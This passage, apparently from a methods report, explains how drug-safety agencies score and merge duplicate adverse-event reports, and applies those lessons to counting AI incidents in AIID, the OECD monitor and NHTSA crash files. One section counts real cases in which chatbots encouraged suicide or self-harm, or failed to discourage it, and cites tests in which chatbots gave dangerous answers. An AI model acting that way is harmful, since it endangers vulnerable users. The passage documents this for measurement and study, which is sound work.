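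The free-text accounts were more alike. Janiczak and colleagues used a language model to turn each account into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the similarity of the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. The median similarity was 0.87 for duplicate pairs and 0.48 for random non-duplicate pairs. With a cut-off of 0.72, the method identified 96% of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 6% of the other pairs.

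That comparison was too easy, because a random pair might match a diabetic with one problem to an arthritis patient with another. When the researchers compared only reports from the same review, the median for non-duplicates rose to 0.67. A cut-off of 0.76 then caught 92% of the duplicates but wrongly flagged 30% of the non-duplicates.

Suppose a safety reviewer has 100 reports about one drug and one reaction. The reports form 4,950 pairs, 20 of which are duplicates. At these rates the program would find about 18 of the 20 and also flag about 1,480 pairs of reports about different patients. Similar wording is useful evidence of duplication, but it cannot confirm a duplicate among reports of the same drug and reaction, where reviewers most need an answer.

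### Why the estimate for VigiBase is only 2.5%

Tregunno and colleagues searched VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 with vigiMatch, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's matching algorithm, and flagged 2.5% of them as suspected duplicates. The sixteenfold difference between this figure and the one for FAERS does not mean that VigiBase had proportionally fewer duplicates.

The two studies counted different things. The algorithm flagged 48,000 clusters of reports, equal to 2.5% of the 1.9 million reports it could assess, so the estimate seems to count each cluster once. Counting each of the 237 sets in the FDA's sample once gives 10% instead of 39%.

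The FDA's sample was also far from random. The agency had gathered the reports to investigate suspected dangers, and such reviews tend to include serious and published cases. These cases also had more suspected duplicates in VigiBase, at 11% for reports from the literature and 5% for reports of deaths, compared with 0.5% for reports from consumers.

Finally, the FDA's reviewers could read the full accounts, while vigiMatch had only anonymised, coded fields. Nearly half of the 3.7 million VigiBase reports from those years contained too little information for the algorithm to match them. Only 33% of American reports and 20% of reports from lawyers contained enough. The 2.5% figure therefore excludes duplicates among the reports that the algorithm couldn't match for lack of information.

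Some of the flagged reports were not duplicates, which pushes the estimate the other way. Of the flagged reports they checked, the national agencies judged 86% of the British, 64% of the Danish and 33% of the Spanish ones to be confirmed or likely duplicates.

Neither 39% nor 2.5% is a good estimate for a whole database today. The totals that Panajotovikj and Mestres give for the end of 2025 imply that removing duplicates shrank FAERS by 23% and VigiBase by 7%, but those figures also depend on the method used to find duplicates. The overall rate may not be a useful guide to the rate for a single topic. Kiguba and colleagues cite a review of 141 American reports of a blood disorder after quinine, 20% of which were duplicates. They also cite 3,572 VigiBase reports of heart inflammation after clozapine, 8% of which were duplicates.

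### Adding up the evidence

The simplest programs use fixed rules. A rule might flag two reports if the age, sex, drug and reaction all agree. It would miss the two reports from Ohio, because their reaction terms differ, and wrongly flag many pairs of reports about different elderly women who got a rash from the same common antibiotic. The agencies in Britain, Denmark and Spain all used rules of this kind, but 60% of the duplicates that vigiMatch found were new to the British agency, 38% to the Danish and 89% to the Spanish. Sometimes the rules had missed a pair, but more often they had flagged so many pairs that staff had little time to examine each one.

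Probabilistic matching scores a pair of reports field by field. To save time, vigiMatch first discards most pairs, keeping only those that share at least one drug and one broad class of reaction, a step known as blocking. Facial swelling and angioedema both count as skin disorders, so the Ohio pair would pass this step. Blocking misses duplicates whose senders named entirely different drugs, but such pairs would rarely score highly anyway.

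Norén (2005), in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*, gives the formula for scoring the remaining pairs:

weight of a field = log₂ (probability of these two values if the reports describe the same case ÷ probability if the reports are unrelated)

Each field's weight is a base-2 log-likelihood ratio. A weight of 1 means that the two reports' values for that field are twice as likely if the reports describe the same case as if they describe different cases. A weight of 2 means four times as likely, and a weight of 10 means about a thousand times. A negative weight is evidence against a match. The program adds the weights of all the fields to get a total score.

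In the formula, a shared rare drug counts for more than a shared common one because unrelated reports are less likely to have it in common. The published weights imply that aspirin appeared on about 3% of VigiBase reports at the time. If one report lists aspirin, an unrelated report has about a 3% chance of listing it too, while a duplicate very probably will. Agreement on aspirin therefore multiplies the odds of a match by about 27, a weight of 4.77. For a drug that appears on one report in 100,000, agreement multiplies the odds by about 80,000, a weight of 16.3.

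Penalties depend on how often true duplicates disagree. The underlying statistical model assumes that each reporter either records the true value (a hit), records an unrelated value (a miss) or leaves the field blank. Norén estimated from 38 groups of known duplicates that misses happen about 11% of the time for drugs and 39% of the time for reactions. A mismatched drug therefore costs 2.30 points and a mismatched reaction term only 0.68. Different sexes cost 3.22, because reporters rarely get the patient's sex wrong. A blank neither adds nor subtracts anything. (Kiguba and colleagues describe hits as adverse events and misses as non-events, which is a mistake.)

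Near matches on ages and dates should also count, since two people may remember the same event as happening a few days apart. In *Duplicate detection in adverse drug reaction surveillance* (Norén, Orre and colleagues, 2007), onset dates up to 107 days apart still add to the score, though an exact match adds much more. The program also reduces the score when the matching drugs and reactions often occur together. Otherwise, two drugs that doctors usually prescribe together would count as two independent signs of a duplicate.

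### The Ohio reports, scored by hand

The table applies the published weights to the two reports from Ohio, assuming that the blood-pressure drug appears on one report in 200 and that each unmatched reaction term incurs the full penalty. It leaves out the correction for drugs and reactions that often occur together. The last column shows the result if the company calls the woman back and fills in the missing details.

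| Field | Doctor's report | Company's report | Score as sent | Score after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | Female | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Country | United States | United States | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Drug | Blood-pressure tablet | The same | 7.32 | 7.32 |
| Reaction | Angioedema | Facial swelling | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Age | 61 | "Adult", later 61 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Date of onset | Full date | Missing, later the same date | 0 | 12.0 |
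| Outcome | Recovered | Missing, later recovered | 0 | 0.97 |
| **Total** | | | **7.7** | **25.8** |

Norén and colleagues set the threshold for a suspected duplicate at 37.6, so the program would flag neither version.

The threshold is high because almost all pairs are unrelated. Norén and colleagues assumed that 5% of the 3 million reports then in the database had a duplicate, which gives a random pair a one in 60 million chance of being a match. A score of about 26 multiplies the odds by 60 million, which in theory raises the chance of a match to only 50%. The researchers needed nearly 12 more points to be 95% sure of a match and to allow for the range of scores that real pairs received.

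In this example, a second shared drug could determine whether the program flags the pair. If both reports also named a drug found on one report in 100,000, the later total would rise to 42.1 and the program would flag them. If the second drug were aspirin, the total would be only 30.6.

Country can make just as much difference. Two American reports get 1.03 points for coming from the same country, but two Icelandic ones get 18.45, because so few reports come from Iceland. If the Ohio case came from Reykjavik and nothing else changed, the later total would be 43.3, and the program would flag the two reports it did not flag when they came from the United States.

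The company's report, as first sent, could not match anything, because it would score less than 30 even against an exact copy of itself, however rare the reaction term. When Norén and colleagues screened the whole database, they found that 1.8% of reports were suspected duplicates and more than 30% were unmatchable in this way. They considered the unmatchable reports the more serious problem, because an agency can remove a confirmed duplicate but no algorithm can supply missing facts.

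### Different patients who look the same

In a test on 1,559 Norwegian reports, the program flagged 17 pairs as duplicates. Twelve of these were among the 19 duplicates that Norway's drug agency had already identified, giving a recall of 63% and a precision of 71%.

The pair with the highest score was not on that list. The two reports shared six drugs but no reaction terms, and the ages and dates differed slightly. The Norwegian agency confirmed that two doctors at one hospital had reported the same patient. Counting this pair as a duplicate raises the precision to at least 76%.

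The program wrongly linked three reports from a single dentist. They concerned female patients aged 8, 18 and 29, and listed the same drug, reaction and date. A database that merged them would count three patients as one. A missed duplicate makes a drug look more dangerous than it is, but a false merger can hide a real cluster, such as several people harmed by one bad batch.

Near-duplicates like these are common. In the study by Tregunno and colleagues, 53% of the suspected duplicates in the Spanish data, 31% in the Danish and 11% in the British were related but distinct reports. Some described twins or patients in the same clinical trial, and others described separate reactions in one patient. Spain's figure may be high because its regional centres had already removed many true duplicates.

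How a program groups reports can make false mergers worse. The 2007 screen linked reports in chains, so if report A matched B and B matched C, all three went into one group even if A and C did not match. One false link could join two real groups of duplicates. Requiring every report in a group to match every other avoids this but splits some real groups.

### vigiMatch2025

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used vigiMatch for more than a decade. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (October 2026) describe a successor, vigiMatch2025, in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* and compare it with the version in use, which they call vigiMatch2017.

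The new version measures how rare a drug or reaction is by its frequency in the country that sent the reports, and uses worldwide frequencies only when the two reports come from different countries. It no longer adds points for a shared country, which removes the Icelandic problem. It also ignores the outcome, because follow-up reports are often sent to update it.

The new version makes more use of dates than the old one, which compared one onset date per report. It collects the start and end dates of drugs and reactions, including dates in the free text, and gives partial credit for dates a few days apart. Two reports are much less likely to share four dates by chance than to share one.

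Another new feature records whether one report cites the other's case number from an earlier transmission. In an early check, only 76% of these links were correct, so the program treats them as one more piece of evidence rather than as proof. They exist for only about 65,000 pairs of reports.

The program learns from examples how much weight to give each feature. Barrett and colleagues had 1,817 labelled pairs, 946 of them duplicates, and used 60% of the pairs for training. They added millions of random pairs, almost all of which would be unrelated. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method, to separate duplicates from other pairs, with separate models for drugs and vaccines. Each model is still a weighted sum, so a reviewer can see which fields led it to flag a pair. However, earlier versions of the algorithm had found some of the training examples, so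 duplicates that no version can find are probably underrepresented.

To measure precision, Barrett and colleagues gave each model random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100 as duplicates, and a doctor judged each flagged pair. To measure recall, they used duplicates that drug agencies in the United States, Britain, Spain and the Netherlands had identified, along with some of their own.

| | vigiMatch2017, drugs | vigiMatch2025, drugs | vigiMatch2025, vaccines |
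|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs needed for 100 flags | 22.2 billion | 20.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Precision | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Recall across the test sets | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

The gain in recall is the more convincing result for drugs. Even with its case-number feature switched off, vigiMatch2025 found more duplicates than the old version in every test set. That feature gives it an advantage because many of the European test pairs came from the same case-number field. A human could not have recognised some of the duplicates it missed, because the anonymised VigiBase copies no longer contained enough detail.

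The improvement in precision is less certain. With 100 pairs per model, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 31% to 51% for the old version and from 44% to 64% for the new one. Precision also depends on who judges the pairs. A second author judged the same ones, and agreement with the doctor was good but well short of perfect (kappa 0.67). When they disagreed, the doctor's judgment counted.

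The 92% for vaccines is a real advance, since false alarms had led the centre to stop using the old version on them. But the study left out reports on COVID-19 vaccines, so the figure may not hold for the largest vaccination campaign in the database.

### Forty-two thousand matches, none of 15 correct

vigiMatch2017 performed badly in some countries, which the worldwide averages didn't show. Barrett and colleagues chose two African countries, where they knew the old version raised many false alarms, and a European country for comparison. They ran both versions on every possible pair of reports within each country. The doctor then checked 15 flagged pairs for each version in each country.

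| | African country A | African country B | European country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
| Possible pairs | 181.3 million | 9.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Pairs flagged by vigiMatch2017 | 42,933 | 1,969 | 30 |
| Correct, of 15 checked | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Reports it would remove | 5,679 | 860 | 28 |
| Pairs flagged by vigiMatch2025 | 409 | 137 | 21 |
| Correct, of 15 checked | 6 | 13 | 6 |
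| Reports it would remove | 286 | 120 | 17 |

In country A, the old version would have removed 30% of all reports as duplicates. The doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no real duplicates. Because the sample was so small, up to about a fifth of the flagged pairs could still have been real duplicates. Even then, the old version would have wrongly removed thousands of patients from the country's record.

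The cause is that the old version measured rarity by worldwide frequencies. During a mass treatment campaign, health workers give the same drug to thousands of similar people within a few days, and many of them report the same mild reactions. Suppose the drug appears on one report in 10,000 worldwide but on one in five from the country running the campaign. Two reports that share it get 13.0 points based on worldwide frequencies, but 2.1 based on the country's own. The old version also gave extra points to reports from countries with few reports.

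In the European sample, the new version got 6 of 15 right and the old version got 8 of 15, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, this result fits poorly with Barrett and colleagues' conclusion that the new version did better on every measure. Getting 6 of 15 right in country A is also not accurate enough to justify deleting reports without looking at them.

The number of pairs makes the problem hard. A database of *n* reports contains *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so doubling the reports roughly quadruples the pairs. The 19,042 reports from country A form 181.3 million pairs. The old version flagged only one pair in 4,200 and was right to treat nearly all the others as different cases, but the country still lost almost a third of its reports because of the flagged pairs.

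False matches are a bigger problem in a search of all of VigiBase, because the 26.9 million drug reports in the study form about 362 trillion pairs. A program that wrongly flagged one pair in a million would produce 362 million false matches, more than 13 for every report. vigiMatch2025 produced far fewer, with 46 false matches in 20.5 billion pairs, or about one in 450 million. At that rate, a full search would still produce roughly 810,000 false matches alongside 950,000 true ones.

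People could not check all 1.76 million pairs. The British agency took about six hours to review 100 clusters for Tregunno and colleagues. If each pair took as long as a cluster, the review would need more than 100,000 hours. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches but miss more duplicates. Barrett and colleagues suggest a second program, possibly a large language model, that would examine only the flagged pairs and separate duplicates from lookalikes. It could spend much longer on each pair, because the first program would already have discarded almost all the others.

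### Which report to keep

Once an agency knows that both reports from Ohio describe the same woman, it still has to decide which record to count. Norén raised this question in 2005. Twenty years later, Janiczak and colleagues mentioned three options: the first report to arrive, the one with the highest quality score, or a new record that combines the whole set. They knew of no published research that had tested these options.

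Which report the agency keeps can change what the database appears to contain, because reports in the same set often disagree. In the FDA's sample, reports disagreed on the reaction terms in 71% of the sets and on the suspected drugs in 30%. The woman counts as a case of angioedema reported by a physician if the agency keeps the doctor's report, and as a case of facial swelling reported by a consumer if it keeps the company's.

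Keeping the first report is simple and leaves little room for manipulation, but it discards anything learned later, including whether the patient died. Keeping the most complete report would favour the doctor's, which scored 0.90 on the vigiGrade scale against 0.28 for the company's. But a poorly documented second suspected drug lowers a report's score, so the agency may keep a report that omits that drug and delete the only one that mentions it, even though the drug might have caused the reaction.

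Combining the reports preserves more information. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017), which sets out rules on duplicates, provides for a master report. According to Kiguba and colleagues' summary, staff either add missing details to one of the existing reports or build a new one from the whole set. The originals stay in the database so that others can trace the decision, but analysts no longer count them. When the reports contradict each other, staff should ask the people who sent them. If nobody replies, the agency may have to keep both reaction terms, and the woman will then be counted once under angioedema and once under facial swelling.

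## Counting one AI incident once

A drug agency can merge the two reports from Ohio because they describe one woman and one reaction. AI incidents have no such natural unit. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an AIID entry about a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. According to one attached article, 54 workers needed treatment, while according to the headline of another, 24 went to hospital. AIID counts one incident, but if a medicine had harmed the same workers, a drug database would count a case for each of them.

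The choice of unit affects trends as well as totals. Suppose one accident hurts 54 patients this year, and 54 accidents hurt one patient each next year. The number of incidents rises from one to 54, while the number of patients hurt stays the same.

### Harms with no clear edges

Paeth and colleagues describe the kinds of incident that AIID's editors find hardest to record. One example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care and the families faced severe financial burdens. AIID has one entry for the scandal, but a database could reasonably have one for every family. Whatever date the editors give the single entry, a chart of incidents by year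 will show several years of harm under a single year.

Disinformation campaigns also run for years and change over time. AIID has an entry for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and another for Russia's use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine. An analyst who counts both may be counting the deepfake twice, but dropping the broader entry would lose any parts of the campaign that journalists didn't cover separately.

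A system can also fail many people in the same way. AIID has separate entries for some Tesla crashes, including a tunnel pile-up caused by sudden braking, but a single entry for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. The sources often group such crashes without enough detail to tell them apart. With a chatbot that has millions of users, even a rare error can affect thousands of people, and hardly any of those cases will make the news.

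Some harms have no identifiable victim. YouTube reportedly recommended more videos alleging election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any one viewer was injured, but the effect on public life may have been serious. AIID records such events as incidents, and Paeth and colleagues consider them perhaps the hardest to compare with others. A raw total counts the YouTube entry and the punctured can as one incident each.

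### How AIID groups its reports

AIID attaches all the reports about an event to one incident. The copy of the database that Mengesha and colleagues used held 6,787 reports on 1,405 incidents. Counting reports instead of incidents would give a total nearly five times as high, and the incidents with the most press coverage would dominate it.

AIID's editors have proposed recording repeated failures as "variants". A variant has the same causes as a known incident, involves the same AI system and does similar harm. If the pharmacy chatbot that misled the man in Leeds gave a woman in Hull the same advice, her overdose would be a variant of his. This saves the editors from writing a full entry for every victim. But an analyst who counted only the original incidents would count one, whether the chatbot had misled two people or 2,000.

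When news coverage treats related events as one story, database editors sometimes give them a single title and description. Ten similar frauds may therefore count as ten incidents if ten newspapers describe them separately, but as one if they appear together in a round-up article. The total then depends partly on how journalists report the events. Editors would find this hard to avoid, because a round-up may not contain enough detail for ten entries.

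### How AIM turns articles into entries

The OECD's monitor has no editors to make these choices, so its count depends on how software groups news articles. According to the OECD's methodology, the software groups them twice, at the beginning and end of the process.

Event Registry first groups articles about the same occurrence into an event. About 1,000 events with AI-related tags reach AIM each day, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o filter and classify them. AIM drops an event if none of its articles describes an incident or a hazard.

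A third model, o3-mini, writes the summary from three of the articles. The software compares this summary with those of existing entries and picks out the ten most similar. Then o3-mini checks whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it finds no match, the event becomes a new entry in AIM.

The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old, and AIM keeps adding articles to an event for four days after Event Registry first records it. This captures the peak of the coverage, but the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be misclassified as a separate event.

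The final comparison should catch some of those articles, but it has two weaknesses. AIM writes each entry's summary when it adds the entry, so an article about a victim's death may have to match a summary written while the victim was still in hospital. The comparison also covers only ten candidates. If AIM already has dozens of entries about chatbots and suicide, the right one may not be among the ten, and a better language model would not fix that.

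The table shows what could happen to the incident in Leeds if the story stayed in the news.

| Time since the first story | Coverage | Likely result in AIM | Likely result in AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | Local newspaper reports the overdose | New entry | New incident |
| Two days | Two national outlets repeat the story | Added to the entry | Added to the incident |
| Three weeks | Doctors warn about pharmacy chatbots and mention the case | Possible second entry | Added to the incident |
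| Four months | The man sues the pharmacy chain | Possible third entry | Added to the incident |
| Twenty months | The two sides settle | Possible fourth entry | Added to the incident |

One man would then have up to four entries, spread over almost two years, and the later ones would look like new harm.

Late coverage is common. The press reports of self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied had a median delay of about 17 days. That figure is only roughly comparable to AIM's four days, which run from the first coverage rather than from the crash. Still, it suggests that many of the articles would arrive too late.

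According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, the model used until November 2024 had a precision of 89% and a recall of 90% at recognising sentences that described an AI incident. That test did not cover grouping, so a model could recognise every article about the man in Leeds and still leave him with four entries. The current methodology gives no error rate for grouping.

### Seventy-seven entries and three cases

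Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. AIM limits each download to 100 results, so they combined several downloads and found 77 matching entries for 2025. Most were about actual self-harm or the lawsuits that followed, or were composite narratives, which are articles about a general pattern that AIM had stored as single events. After they removed the composites and merged the duplicates, three cases remained.

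A language model was also used to search AIID and estimate how many harms each matching entry represented. The two databases gave very different numbers for the same year.

| Figure for 2025 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 77 | Matching AIM entries |
| 3 | Separate cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm behind those entries |
| 4 | Harms in the three cases |
| 12 | Matching AIID entries |
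| 6 | AIID entries about one person's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts |
| 10,014–110,025 | The language model's estimate of the harms behind all 12 AIID entries |

Three of the other six AIID entries were safety tests in which chatbots had given dangerous answers, and three were composite narratives. Two of the composites accounted for almost all of the final range. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms.

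Mengesha and colleagues treat the bottom of the range as a minimum, but 10,014 does not look like a safe one. A user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts may have received a good answer, and a harmful character does not necessarily mean a harmful conversation. The researchers compared their model with human raters on whether entries matched the question, but report no such comparison for the harm estimates. Their separate estimate from usage data runs into the millions, so the true number may well exceed 10,014, but these 12 entries cannot establish that.

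The change from 2024 depends even more on whether we count entries, cases or harms. AIM's matching entries rose nearly tenfold, from eight to 77, but the separate cases they describe rose only from one to three. AIID's entries rose sixfold, from two to 12, while the estimated harms they cover rose about 5,000-fold, from two to at least 10,014. None of these increases is a good measure of how much more often chatbots failed suicidal users.

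Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much harm goes unrecorded that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound. That may be true of many totals, but the argument is less useful for trends, because the share of surplus entries can change. In this example, seven of AIM's eight entries for 2024 were surplus (88%), compared with 74 of 77 for 2025 (96%). More entries also don't necessarily mean better coverage. For 2025, AIM had more than six times as many matching entries as AIID but only half as many individual cases.

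### Several companies, one crash

A car crash should be easier to count, since it happens at one place and time. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order requiring certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers vehicles that drive themselves and vehicles with driver assistance, which steer and control their speed while a human stays attentive. A crash counts only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it.

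Even for crashes, the unit being counted needs a definition. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that a vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the van behind it swerves into a parked car, the robotaxi's operator may have to report the crash.

The original order also produced several reports of the same crash. In a comment on the rules, Auto Innovators (2021), which represents carmakers, described a car with a camera, a radar and processors from three different suppliers. If it crashed with driver assistance switched on, NHTSA might receive four reports, one from the carmaker and one from each supplier. The carmakers wanted fewer obligations, but the example followed NHTSA's own guidance on who had to report. Each company might also have to update its report. *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under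 different levels of driving automation* (2023) mentions a follow-up after ten days and later updates. It removed duplicates by matching records on place and time.

NHTSA gives each crash report its own number, and updates keep that number but get a new version. The Same Incident ID field links different companies' reports of one crash, and the Same Vehicle ID field shows whether one vehicle has been in several crashes. According to NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* (2025), the agency added a field in 2023 where a company names others that should be reporting the same crash.

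NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that if a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong, the Same Incident ID may be missing, inaccurate or differ between versions of the same report. The agency's own charts may therefore count some crashes twice. Outsiders would struggle to correct these errors, because the public files give only the month and year of the crash, leave out the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number and may hide the address.

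*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measures how much duplication the files contain. It covers only self-driving vehicles and begins with 3,773 filings.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the latest version of each report | 437 | 3,336 |
| Drop crashes without confirmed automated driving | 83 | 3,253 |
| Drop crashes in parking lots | 222 | 3,031 |
| Merge reports of the same crash | 363 | 2,668 |

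Of the 3,031 reports that reached the last step, 12% were repeats, spread unevenly among companies. The Same Incident ID linked 149 groups of reports from Cruise and its owner General Motors, and 139 from Waymo and the transport company Transdev. Counting reports instead of crashes would make Cruise's and Waymo's vehicles look worse than those of a company that works alone.

After these merges, Jang found only five more pairs of duplicates, or 0.19% of the crashes. The narratives in each pair cited each other's report numbers, which makes the matches convincing. A duplicate without such a citation would be much harder to find, so 0.19% is better read as a minimum. The figure also doesn't measure how often the field wrongly joins two different crashes. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) took the extra precaution of comparing possible duplicates on the timing, the other party, the vehicles'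 movements and the severity of injuries.

NHTSA has since tried to prevent duplicates instead of removing them later. Under an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025, only one company generally has to report a crash, unless another has different information. Companies no longer send scheduled updates when they have nothing new to add. These changes save work but leave companies to judge whether their information differs enough to matter. A supplier whose sensor data contradicts the carmaker's account should still report, but may have commercial reasons not to.

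The amendment also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. For instance, if another car hits a self-driving one and causes less than $1,000 in damage, the operator need not report it unless the crash meets one of the more serious criteria, such as an injury that needs hospital treatment. A fall in the number of reports after June 2025 could therefore come from fewer duplicates, narrower reporting rules or safer driving.

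### What drug-report matching can offer

Drug agencies match reports by adding up evidence from shared dates, drugs, reactions and other details. Some similar evidence is available for AI incidents, but it is not always as strong.

Dates are useful for matching reports of the same crash if the analyst has the exact day, as NHTSA does. A shared month is much weaker evidence, because NHTSA's files for 2025 contain 1,021 self-driving crashes, or about 85 a month, by Mengesha and colleagues' count. Records of other AI incidents may not give a date for the harm. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with company filings, and for 865 of them the records did not report when the harm began, so they used the date under which a database listed the incident. Two databases can list the same incident months apart, so a program that penalised different dates would miss the match.

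Rare names should be more useful for matching reports. News stories often identify the victim, the town or the police force, whereas anonymised drug reports do not name the patient. The company's name is usually poor evidence of a match because the same few companies appear in many incidents, just as aspirin appears in many drug reports. Alphabet was involved in 86 of the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla linked to US-listed companies, so within that group a shared mention of Alphabet would raise the odds of a match less than fourfold. A program should also avoid counting "OpenAI" and "ChatGPT" as two independent clues, because they nearly always appear together.

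Russo and colleagues tested text similarity on AIID, using 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. Their program compares texts by meaning, as in the test on the FDA's reports, and ranks existing incidents by how closely they resemble a new report. They trained it on three-quarters of the data and tested it on 475 reports.

| Method | Correct incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.4% |
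| Trained language model, titles only | 77.2% |
| Trained language model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% |

This would help an editor who now has to search through hundreds of incidents. Accuracy also held up fairly well when the researchers added training data in the order the reports arrived. It was 92.1% with the oldest 571 reports and 95.3% with all 2,855, though it dipped to 88.3% in between.

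The test was still easier than the editors' job. Every report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the program never had to decide whether a report described a new incident, and that decision determines the count. Editors may also have written some of the incident descriptions after reading the reports used in the test, which would make the descriptions and reports more alike. Russo and colleagues have not yet tried the program in AIID's daily work.

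Similar wording is likely to mislead most when different incidents resemble one another. In the FDA's sample, text similarity wrongly flagged 30% of unrelated pairs when the reports came from the same safety review. Two frauds that use the same deepfake script against different pensioners would be similarly hard to tell apart. The task is harder in AIM than the one Russo and colleagues set, because AIM has many thousands of entries and some already describe the same event.

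Shared identifiers are the best evidence when they exist, as Jang's five pairs show. A court case number could connect articles about a lawsuit, even years after the first story, but it would not always identify one incident, because a single lawsuit can cover many victims. Shared web addresses show when two databases have used the same article, but AIID can attach one article to several incidents.

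In the largest merger of AI incident records described here, Allmendinger and colleagues combined AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. They counted a continuing episode and any later lawsuits or investigations as one incident. This left 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came only from AIM. AIM alone had listed 9,218 incidents in the spring of 2026, several months before they collected their data. The difference between 9,218 and 6,129 probably includes entries without actual harm, duplicates within AIM and events that the other two databases also covered, so it does not measure how many AIM entries were duplicates. The researchers report good agreement between coders on labels such as the type of risk, but this does not show that they merged the right records.

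The drug method fails when one report covers several incidents. A matching program checks whether two reports describe the same case, which has a yes-or-no answer when each case is one patient. Suppose one article describes a teenager's suicide in Texas, another describes a man's suicide in Ohio, and a third discusses both. The third article overlaps with each of the others, so a program that groups all linked reports together would count the two deaths as one incident. A program that kept the articles separate would count three. To count two, the database has to record that the third article covers both deaths and does not add another incident.

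## Wrong codes and disagreement between coders

After editors decide that several articles describe one incident, someone must label the incident by type. Most published statistics are counts of these labels, so a wrong label can remove an event from a total just as a lost report can.

### One swelling, several terms

Coders of drug reports choose terms for reactions from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which has five levels. They match the reporter's words to one of more than 80,000 lowest level terms. Each of these belongs to one of over 25,000 preferred terms, the level at which analysts usually count. Two more levels connect the preferred terms to 27 broad classes, most of them organ systems.

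The woman in Ohio had swelling of the lips and tongue after she started a blood-pressure tablet. A coder could reasonably record this under any of four preferred terms: angioedema, facial swelling, lip swelling or swollen tongue. Angioedema is a diagnosis, and a careful coder will not infer it from a caller who says only that her face swelled. The choice matters because MedDRA puts angioedema and facial swelling primarily under skin disorders, and lip swelling and swollen tongue primarily under gastrointestinal disorders. An analyst who looks only at skin disorders might miss her case if it was coded as lip swelling or swollen tongue.

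Suppose that 100 patients have this reaction, and that coders file 40 under angioedema, 35 under facial swelling and 25 under lip swelling. A search for angioedema finds 40 of the 100. If a company then tells its coders to use "angioedema" more freely, the count could double even if the number of patients with the reaction stays the same.

Analysts deal with this by searching for many terms at once. MedDRA has ready-made lists called Standardised MedDRA Queries, and the one for angioedema covers all four terms. It would find all 100 patients, but also people whose faces swelled because of an infected tooth. Searching for grouped terms therefore raises recall but lowers precision, and it misses any case that a coder filed under a term outside the list.

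Only 29% of the sets of duplicate reports that FDA reviewers identified had the same reaction terms in every report, though some of the differences came from what the reporters wrote rather than from coding.

Reporters also enter drug names in different ways. Lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, may appear under its generic name, under a brand name such as Zestril, with the strength attached or with a misspelling. If 55 of 100 reports use the plain generic name, a search for it misses the other 45. Name-cleaning programs convert these versions to the active ingredient, using a product dictionary and allowing for some spelling mistakes. If they allow for too many, they can merge different drugs. Hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, differ by three letters. Merging them would mix up a drug that might have caused an allergic reaction with one that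 doctors give to treat it.

### Deaths filed under other headings

Medical device reports use a much simpler code. The reporter, usually the manufacturer, files each event in MAUDE as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other". The FDA requires the "death" code if the device may have caused or contributed to a death, or if nobody knows why the patient died.

Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, used a language-processing program to look for reports in which the patient had died but the reporter had chosen a category other than death. According to the summary on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, about 17% of the events that ended in death were in other categories. A user who filters for "death" therefore misses about 20 deaths for every 100 found.

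The share can be higher for a single product. Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter* describes a study of MitraClip, a device that repairs leaking heart valves. Reporters had filed 97 of 392 patient deaths (24.7%) as injuries or malfunctions. The reports used phrases such as "expired" and "passed away". If the makers of a rival device filed patient deaths more carefully, comparing the two death counts would unfairly favour MitraClip.

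Some of these codes may have been right, since a patient with a working implant can die of something unrelated. But wrong codes distort totals and also affect which reports get read. According to the *Implant Files*, an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, FDA staff read every report that notes a death but cannot review most of the others, so they are much less likely to read the report if a manufacturer files a death as a malfunction.

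A report can also be wrongly coded as a death when the death was unrelated to the device. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI-enabled devices. Of these, 91% had the code for a malfunction and only two had the code for a death. Both people who died used the same blood glucose meter, and according to both reports, the death was unrelated to the meter.

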